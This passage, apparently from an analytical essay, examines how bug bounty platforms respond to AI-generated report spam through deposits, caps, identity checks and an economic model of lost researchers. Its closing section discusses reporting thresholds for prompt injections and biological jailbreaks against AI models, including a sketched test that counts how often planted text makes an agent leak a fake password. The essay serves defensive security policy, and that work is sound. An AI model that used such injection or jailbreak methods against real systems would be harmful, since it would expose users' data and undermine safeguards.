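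Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs outside a browser, is stricter with newcomers. Its volunteers received over 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, more than they could handle. Node.js set a minimum Signal of 1.0 but at first let newcomers send a limited number of reports (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). Since 19 February, people with no Signal have had to contact a member of the security team through the chat service Slack instead. Node.js has also stopped paying for reports, but it did so because its outside funding ended (*Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*), not to deter spam.

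Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's security bounty, found that some of the worst accounts seemed to belong to security firms training AI systems. These firms sent thin reports from several accounts and used the triage team's decisions to teach their systems what a valid report looks like. In March 2026, Bugcrowd announced permanent bans for bulk reporting like this and possible 30-day suspensions after ten invalid reports in a row.

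Bugcrowd then capped the number of reports. Its *Submission Limits for MBB Programs* allowed researchers without a proven record five open reports at a time. The later *Submission Limit* allows a new account only one report awaiting review and at most six submissions a week. The one-report limit delays newcomers more when triage is slower. If reviews take two weeks, a newcomer who finds two vulnerabilities on the same day can't send the second for two weeks. The developer's remediation time won't include that delay.

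In May 2025, curl's lead developer announced instant bans for people who sent worthless AI-written reports and said he would charge them for the wasted time if he could (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). Cantina, another bounty platform, does something close to charging them by requiring a deposit for some bounties. According to its *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, researchers get the deposit back if their report is valid or wrong in good faith, but lose it if the report is spam, low-effort or AI-generated, or if it exaggerates the severity.

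Suppose a valid report earns $2,000 and the deposit is $100. Someone who sends unchecked AI reports, 2% of which are valid, would earn an average of $40 a report without a deposit, but lose an average of $58 if Cantina kept the deposit for every invalid one. A careful researcher, 40% of whose reports are valid, would average $800 a report without a deposit and $797 with one, if they lost it only the 3% of the time that staff mistook them for a spammer.

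In this example, the deposit deters the spammer and costs the careful researcher almost nothing. But staff still have to read each report, and they must also decide whether an incorrect one was an honest mistake. A researcher who sincerely disagrees with staff about severity could also lose the deposit.

Filtering is meant to remove bad reports without charging everyone who submits a report. *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, from the security company Sophos, proposes that software should start a clean copy of the product, run the researcher's demonstration and check the claim before a person reads the report. Sophos engineers once spent part of a weekend on a vivid report that turned out to be fabricated.

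OpenAI limits some programmes by both invitation and time. For its bounty on biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) took applications from 23 April to 22 June and also invited specialists it already trusted.

| Measure | Example | Stage it relieves | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working demonstration | GitHub, May 2026 | Triage, and diagnosis before repair | Researchers, in time |
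| Submission cap | Bugcrowd, May 2026 | Triage | Newcomers, and users exposed to flaws not yet reported |
| Deposit | Cantina, by July 2026 | Triage | Researchers, in money at risk |
| Track-record threshold | Node.js, January 2026 | Triage | Newcomers |
| Ban | Bugcrowd, March 2026 | Triage | Spammers, and anyone banned by mistake |
| Invitation-only entry | GitHub, July 2026 | Triage | Researchers without an invitation |
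| Time limit | OpenAI, April to July 2026 | Triage | Researchers who find a flaw too late |
| Lower rewards | GitHub, July 2026 | Triage | Researchers, in income |
| Better filtering | Sophos, 2026 (a proposal) | Triage | The developer or platform that builds the filter |
| Payment for fixes | huntr (a standing offer) | Repair | The developer, in money and review time |

Nearly all of these measures reduce triage work. When repair is the bottleneck, as it increasingly was at curl in 2026, they can shorten the repair queue only by keeping real vulnerabilities out of it. That reduces the engineers' workload without making users safer. None of the measures makes releases more frequent.

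Lower rewards are probably a weak defence against spam. Sridhar and Ng's estimates suggest that halving the average reward would lose a programme only about a tenth of its valid reports, though the best researchers may be more sensitive to the cut. But an AI-written report takes almost no effort to produce, so half of a small expected reward can still make it worth submitting. Curl received reports more frequently after it stopped paying rewards.

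Paying for fixes deserves more attention. According to Help Net Security, Torvalds has asked people who find Linux bugs with AI tools to also write a patch, but he doesn't offer money for it. A reward for patches would attract AI-written ones, and only about a quarter of the patches in 1Password's test were clean. A developer could limit the damage by paying only for patches it adopts and requiring an automated test that fails before the change and passes after it. Its staff would still have to review each patch.

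Outside researchers usually can't patch a hosted AI model, but they could help test a repair. A developer could pay them extra for 20 reworded versions of a reported jailbreak, with the success rate of each. Its staff would otherwise have to write these versions themselves.

### Whether good researchers pay too

Since May, anyone who wants to report to Bugcrowd's paid managed programmes has had to prove their identity, including researchers with excellent records. Bugcrowd's claim that its new controls will not affect researchers who send validated findings with clear steps therefore can't be quite right. The identity check is a small, one-time nuisance for most researchers, but someone who works under a pseudonym, or whose documents the platform won't accept, might have to give up paid reports altogether.

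Shubham Shah, who has contributed to some programmes for a decade, told Help Net Security that he can't see himself continuing to send them original research while they fail to distinguish him from someone with no credibility. Help Net Security expects some experienced researchers to move to invitation-only bounties or keep their research private. Losing researchers with Shah's skills would hurt a programme most, though his view alone isn't evidence that many are leaving.

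HackerOne's approach is to filter out noise early so that credible reports stand out. According to Computing, its chief executive, Kara Sprague, also warned against dismissing AI-generated reports outright, because many recent ones have been better. GitHub accepts AI-assisted findings if the researcher has verified them. Cantina's rule against AI-generated reports is hard to reconcile with this advice if staff apply the rule to reports that were carefully checked but wrong.

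Exemptions based on track record are a more direct answer to Shah. Bugcrowd exempts proven accounts from its cap, and GitHub promises faster responses to researchers it has invited. Code4rena, which runs contests to find flaws in blockchain code, adjusts several rules to a researcher's record. Its *Submission limits* removes the cap for people with a score of at least 0.4 and a verified identity, and its *Submission guidelines* makes a working demonstration optional at the same score. Researchers in the top 50 on certain rival platforms can ask Code4rena to waive its limits on newcomers.

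These exemptions don't help an unknown researcher whose first finding is serious. GitHub's tier may also make disputes about severity more bitter, because one critical finding qualifies a researcher but one high-severity finding does not. A single rating could therefore decide whether the researcher's next high-severity finding earns $20,000 or $5,000.

### A model of what is lost

If participation costs drive away some skilled researchers, the developer saves on triage, but attackers face less competition to find severe vulnerabilities. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) analyses when the saving outweighs the loss of competition. It extends Gal-Or and colleagues' model, in which researchers and attackers race to find severe vulnerabilities in ordinary software, by adding a participation cost for researchers and a handling cost for the developer.

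The model works in four steps:

1. The developer announces a bounty and leaves it unchanged when the platform changes its rules.
2. Skilled researchers join as long as what they expect to gain from the race covers the participation cost. Each new entrant reduces the others' chances, so entry stops when one more researcher would not break even.
3. When the participation cost rises, some researchers leave. Attackers don't submit reports, so they pay nothing extra and all of them stay.
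4. Attackers now find more of the vulnerabilities first. Breach losses rise, while the developer spends less on bounties and on handling reports.

The developer's total cost, leaving out the parts that don't change, is

*C* = *L* + *R* + *βnα*

where:

- *L* is the expected loss from breaches.
- *R* is the expected spending on bounties.
- *n* is the number of skilled researchers.
- *α* is how hard each one searches.
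- *β* is the handling burden that each unit of search effort creates.

In the model's main example, which has ten attackers, a rise in the participation cost cuts the number of researchers from 25.8 to 8.8. (The model allows fractions of a researcher.) Those who remain search about 17% harder because they have fewer rivals, but total search effort, *nα*, still falls by 60%, from about 9.25 to 3.68.

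This table shows how each part of the developer's cost changes. The split between breach losses and bounties follows from the success rates Oyama and colleagues report.

| Change in cost | *β* = 0 | *β* = 0.20 | *β* = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach losses | +3.57 | +3.57 | +3.57 |
| Bounties | −2.39 | −2.39 | −2.39 |
| Handling reports | 0 | −1.12 | −2.23 |
| Total | +1.18 | +0.06 | −1.05 |

The developer loses 1.18 when handling reports imposes no burden (*β* = 0) and gains 1.05 when the burden is 0.40. Total effort falls by about 5.575, so the developer's net loss is 1.177 − 5.575*β*, which is zero when *β* is about 0.211. Below that point, the developer is worse off even though it spends less on both bounties and triage.

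These values are in the model's own units, so a burden of 0.40 doesn't correspond to a measured amount of money or time per report, and a developer can't look up its own *β* to compare with 0.211. Oyama and colleagues chose the other numbers to match earlier examples, not from data. The more useful finding is that a break-even point existed in all 14 sets of numbers they tried, and that it rises with the cost of a breach. It fell to 0.118 when they cut that cost from 30 to 10, and rose to 0.849 when they raised it to 100. The developers with the most to lose from a breach therefore need the largest savings on triage to justify strict rules.

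A platform could easily miss the harm, because average earnings and success rates improve even as the programme finds less. In the example, each remaining researcher's chance of winning a race rises from 1.69% to 2.30%.

### How far to trust the result

The model's most serious limitation is that it contains no worthless reports. Its reports come from skilled researchers' search effort, and each unit of effort costs the developer the same to process. The rules are mainly meant to stop spam, so the model omits most of their intended benefit. It is better read as an estimate of the damage when rules also drive away good researchers.

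The verdict also depends on how much attackers stand to gain, which a developer's records do not show. In the main example, attackers gain so much that they find well over half of the vulnerabilities first, even before the rules change. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that attackers exploit only a few per cent of disclosed vulnerabilities in practice. When they reduced the share of vulnerabilities that attackers find first to between 5% and 50%, the break-even burden fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. At a burden of 0.20, the rules would then no longer cause a loss.

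Researchers and attackers may not be looking for the same vulnerabilities. Oyama and colleagues cite data from the research organisation RAND in which the chance that two parties had found the same vulnerability was under 1% after 90 days and about 40% after 14 years. If there is little overlap, attackers will find few of the vulnerabilities that a researcher who leaves would have found.

Attackers may not always avoid bounty platforms either. In 2022 Sophos paid $20,000 for a report of a vulnerability that attackers were already exploiting. It suspects, but cannot prove, that the reporter was connected to them. Identity checks might deter such a person from reporting, but they wouldn't prevent the attack.

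At the main example's values, a developer that can reset its bounty gains nothing from the rules, because it can reduce the number of researchers by offering less money. With a handling burden of 0.20, its best response to the higher participation cost is to raise the bounty from 17.34 to 19.67. Even then, the number of researchers falls from 15.0 to 6.3 and the developer's total cost rises from 14.56 to 14.99. This argument assumes that the size of the bounty controls how many reports arrive, which curl's experience makes doubtful. But the main example's assumption that the bounty stays fixed doesn't always hold either, since GitHub changed its rewards and its entry rules together.

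### A test that developers can use

Oyama and colleagues also offer a test that doesn't require a value for *β*. A new rule has helped the developer if

savings > cost of a breach × fall in valid severe reports.

Limits on reporting save the developer what it would otherwise spend on triage and bounties. In the worst case, attackers find and exploit every vulnerability that researchers would have reported without the limits.

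In a hypothetical example, a rule saves a developer $200,000 a year, and valid severe reports fall from ten to seven. If a breach costs $50,000, the three missing reports could cost the developer at most $150,000, so the rule has helped. At $500,000 per breach, they could cost up to $1.5 million, and the test is inconclusive. The rule would still have helped if attackers found none of the three vulnerabilities, but a single breach would cost more than twice what the rule saved.

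The developer also has to be sure that the rule caused the fall in reports. Reports might have fallen because the product improved, or better AI tools might have produced extra reports that hid the loss. The developer can at least notice a change in reports fairly soon. For the changes in the main example, Oyama and colleagues calculate that a statistical test needs at least 13 reports to detect the fall in reports, but at least 112 breaches to detect the rise in breaches, which is probably more than the developer will ever have.

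The test counts only the developer's own losses. A breach can also harm users, so a rule can pass the test and still leave society worse off.

### Stricter proof for flaws in AI systems

Requiring proof of a concrete effect changes which AI flaws a developer hears about. GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* excludes reports that only show that planted text can influence Copilot, its AI assistant. This exclusion spares GitHub's staff many reports of a known weakness. GitHub may still reward a prompt injection that has a concrete effect, such as exposing data from another repository. But GitHub said in May that users are responsible for injections in content they chose to give an AI tool. If someone asks an assistant to summarise a stranger's document and loses private files, a researcher can't easily tell which rule GitHub would apply.

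OpenAI's 50% success threshold for prompt injections excludes low-effort, unreliable attacks but also gives researchers more work. If an attack's true success rate is 60%, a researcher needs about 150 attempts to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it works more than half the time. OpenAI hasn't asked for that much evidence, but it is hard to show with much less that a borderline attack meets the threshold. Every attempt takes time, may cost money, and could get the researcher's account banned.

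For severe effects, OpenAI could instead require five successes in 100 attempts. An attack that works 10% of the time would pass this test about 98% of the time, while one that works 1% of the time would pass about once in 300 tests.

Sophos' idea of automatic replay suits prompt injection. The developer could put a fake password in a test account, let the agent read the planted text 100 times, and count how often the password leaves the account. No expert has to judge the result. Jailbreaks are harder to filter this way because someone still has to decide whether the answer is correct, detailed and dangerous.

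Demonstrating a flaw can be unsafe. To prove that a chatbot gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, a researcher has to obtain the instructions, store them and send them to the developer. Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. Programmes used to tell researchers to stop at the first sign of a vulnerability to avoid touching customers' data, and Sophos acknowledges that requiring stricter proof conflicts with that rule. Oyama and colleagues describe how triage staff closed GitGuardian's reports of leaked private keys without payment because the company hadn't shown that the keys could be exploited. Showing this would have required carrying out an attack.

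Researchers can test prompt injection with their own accounts and invented secrets, but restricted entry seems justified for biological jailbreaks, even if it saves no triage time. OpenAI checks applicants to its biological bounty and has participants sign a non-disclosure agreement covering every prompt, answer and finding. A capable biologist whom OpenAI doesn't select has no paid way to report a universal jailbreak to it. OpenAI raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000, but stopped accepting GPT-5.5 jailbreaks on 27 July and continued with GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, 2026). Someone who broke GPT-5.5 the next day could no longer earn anything, even if customers were still using it.

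Track-record thresholds work poorly for AI flaws. A high Signal on HackerOne mostly reflects skill with ordinary vulnerabilities, and a biologist or linguist who is very good at finding jailbreaks may have no Signal. A developer could give these people a few guaranteed submissions, as GitHub does, or accept other evidence of expertise, such as published research.

Oyama and colleagues' test is hardest to pass for limits on reporting the most dangerous jailbreaks. If missing one report could help somebody build a biological weapon, no realistic saving on triage would outweigh the harm in the worst case. A developer that needs to reduce its workload in this area would do better to limit narrow, repetitive reports and spend more on filtering than to deter the few specialists who can find a universal jailbreak.
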